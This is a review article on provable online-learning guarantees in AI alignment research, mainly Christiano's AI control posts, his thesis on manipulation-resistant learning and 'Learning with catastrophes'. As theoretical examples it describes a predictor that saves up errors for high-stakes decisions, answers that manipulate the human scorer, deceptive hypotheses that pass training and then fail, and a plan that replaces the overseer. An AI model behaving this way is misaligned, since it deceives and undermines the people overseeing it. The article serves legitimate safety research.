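# Provable online-learning guarantees in AI alignment research, from 2015 to 2026

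## What a worst-case learning guarantee promises

AI alignment research aims to get AI systems to do what their designers and users intend. Most of the work is experimental. Researchers train a system, look for failures and try to remove them. Since about 2015, a smaller group has looked for proofs. They ask what one would have to assume about a learning system and its surroundings to prove that it will make few errors, or no catastrophic ones. Paul Christiano pursued the question in a series of posts on controlling powerful AI, Marcus Hutter's group in its studies of idealised agents, and Vanessa Kosoy in a research programme of her own.

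These researchers want to prove worst-case guarantees, which hold for every data sequence or environment that the assumptions allow, not only on average. Most of the tools come from the theory of online learning, which studies systems that work in rounds. In each round the system answers, receives feedback and updates, and every round counts equally towards its score. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that the word "online" comes from the study of algorithms that must decide before all of their input has arrived.

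### Batch and online guarantees

The more familiar kind of theorem in machine learning is a batch guarantee, which limits a trained system's expected error on new cases from the same probability distribution as its training sample. A spam filter trained on last year's mail therefore has no such guarantee for this year's mail if spammers have changed their habits. Christiano, in Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*, called the batch guarantee "more or less impossible to use rigorously in a realistic scenario", because the data a system receives in use will normally differ from its training data.

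An online guarantee holds without assuming any distribution over the data. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) opens with a guessing game that shows how this is possible. In each round an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the square of the difference. The adversary may follow any pattern or none, and may even choose after seeing the guess. Under these rules no player can guarantee a small total loss, but a player can guarantee a total not much larger than that of repeating the single guess that would have done best over all the rounds.

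The player can achieve this by guessing the average of all the numbers so far. Orabona proves that after T rounds this strategy's total loss exceeds that of the best constant guess by at most 4 + 4 ln T. For a million rounds that is about 59, or 0.00006 per round. The proof holds even if the future doesn't resemble the past, because one new number can shift an average of t numbers only by an amount of order 1/t. The best guess in hindsight therefore moves more and more slowly, and the player can track it.

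The excess is the regret:

Regret = (learner's total loss) − (total loss of the best member of the comparison class)

The comparison class is the set of predictors or policies the learner is measured against, here the constant guesses. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks to zero, and theorists call this a "no-regret" or "sublinear" guarantee. James Hannan gave an algorithm with this guarantee for repeated games in 1957.

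Low regret means that a player does almost as well as the best predictor in a comparison class, so the guarantee is weak if every predictor in the class does badly. Suppose the class contains only constant guesses and the adversary's numbers alternate between 0 and 1. The best constant guess is one half, which has a squared error of one quarter in every round. A player who always guesses one half has no regret but misses an obvious pattern. A rich enough class fixes this, and much of the theory studies how much harder low regret is to achieve as the class grows richer.

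For some classes, an adversary can force an unlimited number of mistakes. With the class of all thresholds, for example, the learner must decide whether a given point lies above or below an unknown cut between 0 and 1. An adversary can always ask about the midpoint of the interval where the cut may still lie, then declare the learner's answer wrong. Some threshold fits every verdict so far, yet the learner errs in every round (or in half of them, if it answers at random). The Littlestone dimension of a class is the maximum number of rounds for which an adversary can declare every answer wrong while some member of the class still fits the verdicts. It is infinite for thresholds. When some member of the class is always right, the dimension equals the best worst-case number of mistakes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that thresholds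 and many similar classes become learnable if the adversary controls only a sufficiently spread-out distribution over questions, and not the exact question.

An online guarantee is stronger than a batch guarantee and can be converted into one by running the algorithm on independent draws from a single distribution. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes this method, called online-to-batch conversion.

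### The mixture bound

One result that recurs throughout this history has a three-line proof. It concerns forecasters who state probabilities and are scored by log loss. A forecaster who gave probability p to what then happened has a loss of −ln p, measured in nats. The loss is 0 for certainty in the right outcome, 0.69 for a fifty-fifty forecast, and 4.6 for a forecast that gave 1% to what happened.

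A Bayesian mixture is a forecaster that averages many hypotheses. Each hypothesis h starts with a prior weight w(h), and the weights sum to one. After every round the mixture multiplies each weight by the probability that h gave to the actual outcome and then rescales, so hypotheses that forecast badly fade. Over a whole sequence x this comes to the same thing as giving x the probability

M(x) = Σ w(h) · h(x), the sum running over all hypotheses.

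The theorem is that, for every sequence x and every hypothesis h, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of h by at most ln(1/w(h)). For the proof, pick any h. The sum M(x) contains the term w(h) · h(x), and no term is negative, so M(x) ≥ w(h) · h(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln h(x) + ln(1/w(h)).

The probability a forecaster assigns to a sequence is the product of its round-by-round forecasts, so −ln M(x) is the mixture's total log loss and −ln h(x) is h's. The derivation appears in this form in an appendix to *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023).

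With one million equally weighted hypotheses, each of weight 10⁻⁶, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats. *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (2022) treats this bound, the logarithm of the class size, as well known. For a hypothesis with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the excess is at most 100 ln 2 ≈ 69 nats. Weights this small arise when the prior halves with each extra bit needed to write a hypothesis down, which gives a 100-bit hypothesis a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

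Neither figure depends on the number of rounds. The excess is at most 13.8 nats after a thousand forecasts or a trillion, and the proof assumed nothing about where x came from. The bound also limits outright mistakes. Suppose one of the million hypotheses always gives probability one to what happens. Its loss is zero, so the mixture's total loss is at most 13.8 nats. Whenever the mixture gives the true outcome a probability of one half or less, its loss is at least 0.69 nats, so this can happen at most 19 times. For the hypothesis of weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit is 100 times. Such a bound appeals to alignment researchers because the maximum number of errors can be calculated in advance, even for a learner that starts out knowing almost nothing.

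### Feedback on one option only

The mixture can rescore every hypothesis after each round because the outcome shows how well each one did, including those the learner didn't follow. Often the learner gets less feedback. In his foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi gives the example of a learner that must choose one of ten labels and finds out only whether its choice was correct. In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", the learner picks one of K options (arms) and sees only that arm's payoff.

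The standard algorithm, Exp3, estimates every arm's loss from the one it observes. It draws an arm at random, favouring those that have done well, and divides the observed loss by the probability of drawing that arm. If it had a one-in-ten chance of choosing an arm and lost 0.4, it records an estimated loss of 4 for that arm and zero for the rest. These estimates are correct on average over the algorithm's random choices, but a single estimate can be very large, and the noise grows with K. Orabona shows that with losses between 0 and 1 the expected regret is at most √(2KT ln K), whereas full feedback gives a bound of order √(T ln K). Another algorithm improves the bandit bound to order √(KT), which is the best possible order.

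The factor K under the square root greatly increases the number of rounds Exp3's bound requires. The bound guarantees an average regret per round of at most ε only once T reaches about 2K ln K / ε². With a million arms and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 2.8 billion rounds, compared with about 2,800 without the factor K. If only one arm in a million is good and nothing distinguishes it in advance, the learner has to pull a large share of the others to find it.

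When a learner hears N advisers who each recommend one of K actions, trying an action tests every adviser who recommended it. The achievable regret over T rounds is then of order √(TK ln(N/K)), so the number of advisers enters only through its logarithm. *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (2025) proves that no algorithm can improve on this order. The advantage disappears when each adviser offers a long plan that can be evaluated only by following it, because each plan is then a separate action to try. Christiano had this case in mind when he wrote in the Arbital post that regret is logarithmic in the size of the class for prediction but in general linear for reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from rewards.

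### Realizability and the grain of truth

The mixture bound compares the learner with its hypotheses, so it shows that the learner does well in absolute terms only if some hypothesis does well. Researchers usually get such a hypothesis by assuming realizability, which means that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, assumes that the data come from an unknown process in a known class, and the mixture's forecasts then converge to the true probabilities. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, make the same assumption about an agent's environment and suggest the class of all computable environments as large enough to satisfy it. No actual computer can work through that class, and a system much smaller than the world it models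 is unlikely to have an exact description of that world among its hypotheses.

A second assumption, the "grain of truth", looks weaker. It comes from game theory. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who meet repeatedly and learn about one another by Bayes' rule. If each player's beliefs give some positive probability to the strategy the opponent has in fact chosen, the players come to predict the game accurately and end in a Nash equilibrium, where each strategy is a best reply to the others. In prediction, a learner has a grain of truth if there is a fixed fraction w > 0 such that M(x) ≥ w · μ(x) for every sequence x, where μ is the true distribution. The proof above relies on this same inequality, so the learner again loses at most ln(1/w) nats more than a forecaster who knows μ.

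The truth need not appear on the learner's list for this to hold, but the gain in generality is small. If M(x) is never less than w · μ(x), we can subtract w · μ from M and rescale the remainder into a probability distribution. M is then a mixture of the truth, with weight w, and that distribution, so the learner forecasts exactly as if the truth had been on its list from the start. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) also use a weaker condition, which requires only that the learner give positive probability to every set of histories whose true probability is positive, without requiring it to be at least a fixed fraction of the true probability.

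Either version is hard to satisfy when the world contains other learners. Each player's list must then include the strategies of opponents who are reasoning about that player, and it is difficult to build a list that contains every best reply to itself. Several impossibility theorems followed Kalai and Lehrer's paper, and for two decades only small classes were known to work.

### Two doors

Every bound so far also depends on a condition of the classical model, that a choice affects only the payoff of its own round. A bad choice can therefore lose the learner at most one round's payoff. Without this condition the guarantees fail, even for a learner with unlimited computing power and a perfect list of hypotheses.

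A learner stands in a corridor with two identical doors. One leads to a room that gives one point per round forever, and the other leads to a pit that gives nothing and has no exit. Staying in the corridor gives half a point per round. The good room is on the left in one possible world and on the right in the other. The learner sees the same things in both worlds until it opens a door, so it must behave the same way in both until then. While it waits, it gets half a point per round in each world. After it opens a door, it gets one point per round in one world and zero in the other, which also averages one half. Its total reward over T rounds, averaged over the two worlds, is therefore T/2 under any strategy. Someone who knew which door was good would get T, so the learner's expected regret is at least T/2 in at least one of the worlds. Regret therefore grows linearly in T, the worst rate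 the theorems consider, even if the learner never opens a door.

The pit is a trap, a state from which the agent can never recover the value it has lost. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the version without a corridor the "Heaven or Hell" problem and sort the literature by how authors deal with it. Most authors assume that every error is recoverable, for instance because someone periodically resets the agent. Leike and colleagues make this assumption explicit in their regret theorem, which requires that an agent that has behaved badly for a while can still regain most of the value by switching to the best policy. Others give the agent prior knowledge, such as a policy known to be safe. A third group lets the agent ask a mentor, a trusted human who knows which door is which, or at least decline to answer, as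 in KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning.

Under the first assumption, that the environment is forgiving, algorithms achieve good regret by trying things out. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) treats it as common knowledge that such agents fall into traps where traps exist. A weaker standard, asymptotic optimality, requires only that the agent eventually do as well as it can from wherever it has ended up. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent in a trap already meets this standard, since all its actions there are equally bad.

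The mixture bound still holds in the two-door example. A learner that gives each world a weight of one half satisfies realizability, and its excess log loss is at most ln 2 (about 0.69 nats, or one bit), but it may incur that loss as it steps into the pit.

### When the errors fall

A bound on total error does not limit when the errors occur. The mixture over a million hypotheses errs at most 19 times, but if most of the weight lies on hypotheses that match the true one for a billion rounds and then differ from it, the learner can make no errors for a billion rounds and then err in the next. Leike and colleagues give an example with two arms, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 1, and a policy that pulls the worse arm in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The policy never stops making mistakes, even though its regret grows only logarithmically, reaching 20 in the first million rounds.

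Low average error is also too weak a requirement when a mistake can be fatal. Suppose a system runs for T rounds and has a 1/√T chance of causing a catastrophe in each round. As T grows, the average risk per round goes to zero, which would count as success in the ordinary theory. But for T = 10,000, the risk is 1% per round, and the chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues therefore treat each payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round and multiply the payoffs instead of adding them. They then set a much stricter requirement, that the gap between the learner's and the mentor's chances of surviving the whole run go to zero.

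Alignment researchers ran into the same difficulty when they tried to use regret bounds in practice. A commenter in the online discussion *“Max out the regret during training” is extremely infeasible* observed that if a system's regret so far is 1,000 below the proven limit, it could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly and still satisfy the theorem. An adversarial predictor could save its errors for the decisions that matter. The reply accepted the arithmetic and proposed running the task 1,001 times, a tiny share of all the training, so that at least one answer must be good. This works only if the task can be repeated and the first thousand wrong answers do no lasting harm.

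## Up to early 2016: Christiano describes powerful learners by regret bounds

Paul Christiano began this line of work in blog posts he wrote as a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley. The blog, supported by a grant from the Future of Life Institute, was about "AI control", his term for getting powerful AI to do what people want. In *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, he described it as "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems". Since the systems he had in mind did not yet exist, he asked conditional questions: if we had an AI that could do X well, could we use it to build one that does Y well? X might be prediction or question-answering, and Y was something people would want from a safe AI, such as running a robot as its owner would wish.

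Anyone who already had an AI that did X well could just try to build Y. Thinking about it in advance requires a definition of "well", and Christiano proposed one in the Arbital post *Online guarantees and AI control*. Arbital's copy is undated, but he last edited the copy of a closely related post, *Handling adversarial errors*, on 11 February 2016, so *Online guarantees* probably dates from about then or somewhat earlier.

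Christiano defines a system as doing X well if it has an online guarantee against a chosen comparison class. If the class contains every strategy a living human could carry out, this defines "human-level predictor" exactly. The definition also covers learning from scarce feedback. A person who sees billions of images, with correct labels for only a few thousand, will also learn from the unlabelled ones, so a system that competes with people has to do the same.

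Regret ranges from logarithmic for prediction to linear for reinforcement learning, depending on to what extent the learner can score a strategy without following it (off-policy learning). When the learner can do this only partly, the regret falls in between.

Christiano admitted that the model was crude. He wrote that even when an algorithm is designed to have an online guarantee, the guarantee does not describe its performance very well. He used the model because it let him argue about a system without assuming anything about the distribution of its data.

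### The predictor that saves up errors

The guarantee compares totals, so a predictor can satisfy it while doing far worse than humans on some questions, as long as it does enough better on others. Christiano imagined data containing a trivial detail that looks random to people but that the predictor can forecast. Each time it forecasts the detail well, it gains a "point". Whenever someone relies on it for an important decision, it uses up a point by giving a completely wrong answer.

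Under log loss, many small gains on trivial predictions can offset disastrous errors on important ones. Suppose each trivial detail is a yes-or-no question on which a human can only say 50%. A predictor that says 72% and is right 72% of the time gains about 0.1 nats on the human per forecast, or 1,000 nats over 10,000 forecasts. This offsets 100 important predictions on which it does 10 nats worse than the human. On each of these, where the human was nearly certain of the right outcome, the predictor gave it a probability of about 1 in 22,000. After all 10,100 predictions the two totals are equal, so the predictor has no regret against the human despite being disastrously wrong on every important prediction.

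The regret term contributes little to the problem. A regret bound against a million human strategies allows 13.8 nats of excess loss, enough for one more error of this size. The other hundred errors come from the predictor's superhuman skill, so a more capable predictor can do more damage under the same guarantee.

Christiano did not expect a real predictor to act like this. He called the behaviour very unnatural and thought nobody should have to design around it. But a proof can use only its stated assumptions, and the human-level guarantee does not rule the behaviour out.

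A team of the predictor and a human could easily beat the predictor alone by using the predictor's forecasts for the trivial details and the human's for the important decisions. In the example, the team's loss is 1,000 nats lower. Christiano therefore suggested comparing the predictor with a class built from the predictor itself, such as all the strategies that humans could carry out while consulting it, or all linear predictors that take its output as one of their inputs. A predictor that satisfied this guarantee could not sacrifice important predictions that a person would have got right.

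He called the repair "an unsatisfying approach, to say the least", and didn't elaborate. One difficulty is that the class changes whenever the predictor does. Improving the predictor by adding the team's strategy to it produces a new predictor, which has its own teams to compete with. The repair also doesn't help with important questions on which human judgment is poor, because the team then has nothing better to use instead. People would most want a superhuman predictor for those questions.

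### When the answer affects its own score

A forecast usually doesn't change what it forecasts. Christiano also considered an agent that receives an input, gives an answer, and then learns a function that assigns a payoff to every possible answer. If a person supplies the payoffs after reading the answer, the answer may have influenced those payoffs. "Maximise the payoff" then has two readings. The agent can treat the payoff function as fixed, predict it, and pick the answer that scores best under it. Or it can predict which payoff function each answer would produce, and pick the answer that leads to the best score.

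Suppose an honest answer would earn 0.8. A manipulative answer would earn 0.3 from the person as she is now, but seeing it would change her mind, and she would then give it 1. On the first reading, an honest agent has no regret, because the honest answer is the best one under the payoffs she actually reports. On the second, the agent must manipulate her to avoid regret, because the manipulative answer would earn 1. Christiano thought guarantees of the first kind were easier to achieve and more useful for AI control. They are easier because the reported function scores all the answers at once, while the agent can observe an answer's effect on the person only by giving it.

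However, the first reading does not rule out manipulation. An agent that gives the manipulative answer afterwards sees a payoff function under which that answer was best, so it also has no regret. The guarantee removes the pressure to manipulate but does not ensure that the agent starts out honest or stays honest.

### Questions without known answers

Some proposals for safe AI need a system that can answer questions nobody knows the answer to. The obvious way to build one is to train a predictor on questions with known answers and then use it on the rest. Christiano thought this might well work, but doubted that anyone could state a property of the predictor that would guarantee success without unappealing assumptions.

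Many models fit the training pairs equally well. One gives the correct answer, and another gives the answer that the trainer would have written down. They agree on every question where the trainer is right. Solomonoff induction, the idealised mixture over all computable hypotheses, may well converge on the second. An online guarantee doesn't help, because it limits errors only on questions where the learner eventually gets feedback, and here it never gets any. Testing doesn't help either. Anyone with a test that distinguished the two models could use it to train the system, and without such a test nobody can check which model the system has learned.

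### Learners as components

Christiano's own designs therefore had a human give feedback while the system was in use. *Steps towards safe AI from online learning* starts from an online learner that answers questions and gets a score between −1 and 1 for each answer. A human overseer, whom Christiano calls Hugh, provides the scores. Before scoring an answer, Hugh may ask the same learner any number of sub-questions. The procedure then picks one of the sub-answers at random for Hugh to score in the same way, with further sub-questions, down to a fixed depth. To act, the system asks the learner what the AI should do and follows the answer.

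The design assumes that the learner maximises its score in each episode separately, regardless of later ones. In *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL*, Christiano said this assumption seemed optimistic, though he noted that most algorithms of the time could meet it.

The mechanism in *Steps* is simple and relies mostly on Hugh. Because he reviews only a small random share of the answers, he can spend a long time on each. He can wait to see whether a building stands up before scoring its design. If he can't read a large program, he can have a second AI look for bugs and reward it for finding them. He can judge an action by asking for a better alternative and comparing the two. If he can't evaluate a conclusion, he can check how the system reached it. Christiano compares this to a society of blind people, who could still be persuaded that a picture shows a horse by evidence about how the classifier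 was trained and tested.

Waiting is also risky, since the plan that eventually scores best may be one that replaces Hugh with a more agreeable judge. *Steps* suggests using a second AI to check for this and giving a very low score to any manipulation that Hugh detects. These precautions are sensible, but they aren't a proof. In *Challenges for safe AI from RL*, Christiano went through the proposal's problems and found none fatal, but he wouldn't have wanted to rely on it. He wanted "actual security arguments" rather than a list of problems that might be incomplete.

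### What one error can cost

Christiano looked for such an argument and concluded, in *Handling adversarial errors*, that the proposal was "completely compromised by adversarial failures". A learner with an online guarantee may still make a few mistakes at any time, so a proof has to assume they come at the worst possible time. Each mistake the theorem counts can also represent many bad decisions. If the overseer checks a random 1% of decisions, the learner will make on average 100 bad decisions for each one that is checked and counted as a mistake, so ten mistakes mean about 1,000 bad decisions.

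The recursive scheme makes the ratio worse. Suppose Hugh asks whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, he asks the same question about 1 to 4,000 and 4,001 to 8,000, and rewards the learner if the three answers are consistent. He then picks one half at random and repeats the check. After about 13 halvings, a single number is left, and he checks by hand whether it is prime. If the learner would pass every possible check, induction shows that all its answers are right.

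Suppose the learner has one false belief, that 1 is prime. There are 1,007 primes in the range, so the right answer is "odd", but the learner counts 1,008 and answers "even". It makes the same mistake for every smaller range that includes 1, so its answers remain consistent. Hugh discovers the error only if his random choices lead to the number 1, which happens once in 8,000 tries. The learner will therefore give about 8,000 wrong answers on average before the feedback corrects it. Christiano took this as evidence of a real flaw in the design, because everything that matters may happen in a small part of the tree of questions that random checks seldom reach.

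Christiano saw three ways to respond. Researchers could give up supervised learning, which seemed a large handicap given how well it worked. They could try to understand it well enough to control when its errors occur, which might be impossible. Or they could build systems that survive a small number of errors even if an adversary chooses when they occur, which was the option he preferred.

He also gave two reasons why errors might come at the worst time, though he called both scenarios outlandish. First, a search through many models might select one that does well in training only because that is how it survives, and that behaves differently in high-stakes situations. This is an early description of a deceptive hypothesis, one that predicts well to gain influence and then errs when the stakes are high. Second, a Bayesian learner may give some weight to the hypothesis that its world is a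 simulation about to change. Until the predicted change, this hypothesis makes the same forecasts as the true one, so no evidence counts against it, and a learner that gives it weight may suddenly act strangely.

The mixture bound limits the harm in the simulation case. Each time the predicted change fails to arrive, the hypothesis loses weight, so this can happen only a limited number of times if the true hypothesis started with a reasonable share. Christiano argued similarly that a deceptive model falls behind an honest one each time it errs, provided that the search has also found an honest one and that selection continues while the system is in use. A system that can tolerate a limited number of bad errors would survive either scenario. He said he would be satisfied to reduce AI control to the problem of building learners with intuitive formal guarantees, even if that turned out to be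 the hardest part. The plan fails if any one of those errors is unsurvivable, a case he took up in May 2016.

To make a design robust in this way, Christiano's *handling errors with arguments* has two learners, Alice and Bob, compete under Hugh's supervision over what a robot should do. He argued that this leads to good behaviour as long as both learners satisfy a suitable online guarantee.

Christiano published ALBA, a more complete design, in February 2016. An overseer, at first a human, trains a learner by rewarding decisions that the overseer approves of. The learner keeps training while in use, on the share of its decisions that the overseer reviews. The human then works with many copies of the trained learner, and this team, which should be more capable than the human alone, oversees the training of a stronger learner. The cycle repeats. Human judgment enters directly at the first stage,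 and every later overseer inherits its strengths and flaws. ALBA therefore needs both low regret from its components and teams that share the human's aims as reliably as their members do. It is hard to say what that reliability would mean for a team whose decisions no human could evaluate.

### The thesis on manipulated feedback

In all these designs the learner depends on the people who score it. Christiano's (2017) doctoral thesis, *Manipulation-resistant online learning*, asked what a learner can guarantee when some of those people lie. The setting is an online marketplace that recommends merchants and learns from customers' reports. A dishonest merchant can pay for good reviews, and an algorithm that maximises reported satisfaction may then recommend that merchant to everyone.

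In the model, each decision serves one user, who then reports a loss. The learner has a set of experts, which are rules for choosing a merchant. Some unknown set H of users reports honestly, while the rest may report anything and may coordinate. The thesis measures regret for the honest users only:

Regret(H) = (total loss of the users in H) − (their total loss had they all followed the single best expert)

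Its bounds hold for every set H at once, so the learner never has to determine who is honest. The bounds are weaker when manipulators are the majority, but they still hold.

One way to get such a bound is to copy each expert once for every possible set of users and let each copy advise only the users in its set. With 1,000 users, this multiplies the number of experts by 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Regret depends on the logarithm of that number, which is only about 693, but no computer could keep track of so many copies. Christiano's algorithms instead run a second learner for each expert to learn which users that expert should advise.

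If a fraction α of the users are manipulative and each user makes k decisions, the extra regret per user is roughly √(kα), up to a constant factor. With 1% manipulators and 100 decisions each, that is about 1 in total, or 0.01 per decision. For a user's first decision it is about 0.1, and this protection is weak if manipulators are common. The bound improves if the learner has access to a social network in which honest users have few manipulative friends. The share of friendships between honest users and manipulators, which is much smaller, then replaces α, and the bound can be useful from the first decision.

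Another chapter, on deciding which merchants or other users each user should deal with, uses a technique that is relevant to the repair in *Online guarantees*. The comparison class consists of modifications to the learner's own current strategy. At each step the algorithm finds a strategy that the modifications under consideration leave unchanged, and Christiano uses this to prove that no group of users could have done much better by dealing only with one another. So a guarantee against modifications of the learner itself is achievable in at least one setting, but the modifications there have a simple form, unlike the class of everything a human could do while consulting the predictor.

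The thesis also proves that pooling users' feedback has limits. In the bandit version, where users see only the loss of the option they choose, Christiano constructs a case with N users and S options in which each user makes S/2 choices. Some large group of users has an option that would have given every member zero loss, yet under any algorithm their combined loss is proportional to the total number of rounds. Without further assumptions, each user must explore the options almost as if alone. Christiano went to OpenAI to work on alignment after his doctorate, according to Daniel Filan's introduction to an interview with him on the podcast AXRP.

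## May 2016: learning with catastrophes

Christiano's earlier designs were meant to survive a few badly timed errors, provided that no single error was disastrous. *Learning with catastrophes*, which he posted on 28 May 2016 and republished on the forum LessWrong in 2019, addresses the case where a single error can be. He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are not willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. A learner that finds out which actions are bad by trying them can't avoid such events without strong assumptions about its data. Christiano proposed letting the learner make its catastrophic mistakes in practice runs, where a judge would identify them.

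### The model

The agent acts in a sequence of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of the agent's observations and actions. Supervised learning is the special case in which a transcript consists of one input and one label.

The model adds an oracle that can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic. In the simplest version, the oracle is a quality-assurance analyst who reads the transcripts. Developers can also make up a series of observations, see how the agent responds, and show the oracle the resulting transcript, so training can start before the agent acts in the world. The agent cannot consult the oracle during a real episode, because nobody has time to review each action before it takes effect.

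An algorithm fails immediately if any real episode produces a catastrophic transcript. Christiano therefore scored each algorithm separately on its probability of catastrophic failure and its total reward if it doesn't fail, so no amount of reward can make up for a catastrophe. The predictor in his earlier post, which offset disastrous errors with thousands of trivial successes, would fail here at its first disastrous error. He also described a batch version, in which catastrophes count only at test time, not during training.

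The oracle should label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible. Without the plausibility condition, the oracle could label a self-driving car's transcript catastrophic because the car mishandled camera images that no real street could produce.

Christiano also changed the benchmark. He assumed that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, no matter what nature does, and he compared the learner with the best of those policies instead of the best policy overall. This change avoids the impossibility result for the corridor with two doors. Suppose the oracle labels a fall into the pit catastrophic. Either door may lead there, so the only catastrophe-free policy is to stay in the corridor. A learner that stays there has no regret against the new benchmark, but it earns only half of what someone who knew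 the right door would earn. Christiano called the new goal slightly weaker than the usual one, but it is much weaker wherever getting the best rewards requires risking a catastrophe.

### Hardening a learner

With unlimited calls to the oracle, the problem becomes easy. Christiano takes any online learning algorithm and "hardens" it by running two steps before each real episode:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and collect the transcripts.
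2. If any transcript is catastrophic, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.

The real episode begins only when the search finds no catastrophe. The search includes the real environment, so the agent has already gone through the coming episode without causing a catastrophe. An agent that acts partly at random must fix its random choices before the search, or it could pass the search and then act differently in the real episode. The search would expose even a deceptive hypothesis, because it covers every series of observations that could trigger the bad behaviour.

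The procedure must also end. Christiano wrote that this is easy to prove if the learner is competent. Step 2 runs at most as many times as the learner needs to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. He left out the proof, but the bound follows from the definition of regret. Suppose the learner's total reward, over rehearsals and real episodes together, never falls more than R points below that of the best catastrophe-free policy. Each time step 2 runs, the learner gets −1 where that policy would have got at least 0, so the learner falls at least one point further behind. It can catch up only in real episodes, and by at most one point in each, because rewards there lie between 0 and 1. After E real episodes, step 2 can therefore have run at most R + E times. If R is 100 and E is 1,000, step 2 runs at most 1,100 times.

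Hardening keeps an online guarantee's limit on the number of errors and confines all catastrophic errors to rehearsal. The argument assumes nothing about how likely any environment is, but R may be very large for a learner that must act as well as predict.

The larger obstacle is finding the inputs that make an agent behave badly. An agent that receives one yes-or-no sensor reading at each step could receive any of 2²⁰, or about a million, series of readings in 20 steps, and it might behave badly after only one of them. Unless something is known about how the agent works, checking the others gives no information about that one. An analyst who needed a minute per series would take two years without a break to check them all, and would have to start again after each correction to the agent. With 100 readings, which hold far less data than a single camera frame, there are about 10³⁰ series,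 and a computer that checked a billion per second would need some 40 trillion years.

Christiano called the exponential search "the big problem with this algorithm" and left open how to design practical algorithms. Researchers soon proved bounds for simpler, bandit versions of the problem.

### An adversary in place of the search

Instead of an exhaustive search, a second learner can look for failures. Christiano set this up as a game between the agent, A, and an adversary, B, which acts as the environment. They take turns, with B choosing what A observes and A choosing what to do. B wins if the oracle labels the resulting transcript catastrophic, and otherwise A wins.

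Before each real episode, A and B play games until B has lost a fixed number, N, in a row. Whenever B wins, the transcript goes into A's training data with a reward of −1 and into B's with a reward of +1. Whenever B loses, the transcript goes into B's training data with a reward of −1. Christiano hoped that if B could not produce a catastrophe by the end of these games, the real environment could not produce one either. This is a form of adversarial training, which means searching for inputs on which a system fails and training it on them.

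Half of the earlier proof still works. Each time B wins, A loses at least one point relative to the best catastrophe-free policy, so B can win at most R + E times and training ends. But the real environment is no longer guaranteed to be among those A has faced, so a series of games without a catastrophe does not prove that the next episode is safe. In the example with 20 readings, an adversary that guesses at random has about one chance in a thousand of finding the single bad series of readings in 1,000 games. Training improves B's chances if failures share a pattern. If A drives badly in all kinds of fog, B can learn from one win in fog to look for others there. If the failure is isolated, B scores −1 in every game before its first win and cannot learn which attempts came close.

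Christiano discussed the adversary further in a companion post, *Red teams*, named after the groups that organisations use to attack their own systems and find weaknesses. He saw "serious problems with this approach" and didn't think it could work on its own, but he expected it to combine well with other techniques. Later experiments tried such adversaries on real models.

One reader of the 2019 copy, avturchin, proposed that the agent also learn to predict the oracle's verdicts and consult its predictions during real episodes, when the oracle is unavailable. Among the plans it predicted would pass, the agent would prefer those that would still pass after small changes, so a car would not try to drift between two pedestrians. Christiano's rules allow this, and it might prevent many accidents. But the predictor is another learned system that may fail on unfamiliar transcripts, and the agent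 would be choosing its actions by whether the predictor approves them.

### Whether any policy is always safe

The convergence argument needs at least one policy that is never catastrophic, whatever the environment does. In the comments on the 2019 copy, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah called this assumption "somewhat strong". If the environment can do anything computable and the oracle looks only at outcomes, then for any observation the oracle would label catastrophic, some environment produces it regardless of what the agent does. No policy is then safe, and hardening never ends. For example, if the oracle labels every transcript in which a pedestrian is hurt as catastrophic, even a policy of keeping the car parked fails, because a pedestrian could trip over the car and be hurt.

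Shah suggested either limiting what the environment can do or having the oracle judge the agent's actions as well as the outcomes, and asked Christiano which he preferred. None of the nine comments is from Christiano, but a reader, rmoehn, pointed out that the post already has the oracle examine actions and requires a catastrophically bad decision. Shah answered that he knew this and wanted to know what such an oracle would have to be like in practice. He suspected that it would end up judging whether the agent's actions were knowably going to cause something bad. In that case, the training would prevent only foreseeable catastrophes, whereas the post appeared to promise that none would happen.

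rmoehn suggested a reason to accept the narrower aim. An agent that had to prevent every catastrophe would spend much of its effort on foreseeing and warding off disasters instead of doing its job. The oracle therefore has to decide when the agent is accountable, and the post doesn't explain how. Shah agreed, and said only that the post should have named this as a property the oracle needs.

Judging decisions makes the assumption far more plausible. A driver whose brakes fail without warning may have no good option left, but steering towards the least harm is not a catastrophically bad decision. The oracle must then check the transcript for earlier bad decisions, because a driver who enters a blind bend too fast may also have no good option left by the time a pedestrian appears. The guarantee also becomes narrower, because it covers only bad decisions within one episode. It does not rule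 out a disaster that no one could have foreseen, or one that builds up from thousands of individually harmless episodes.

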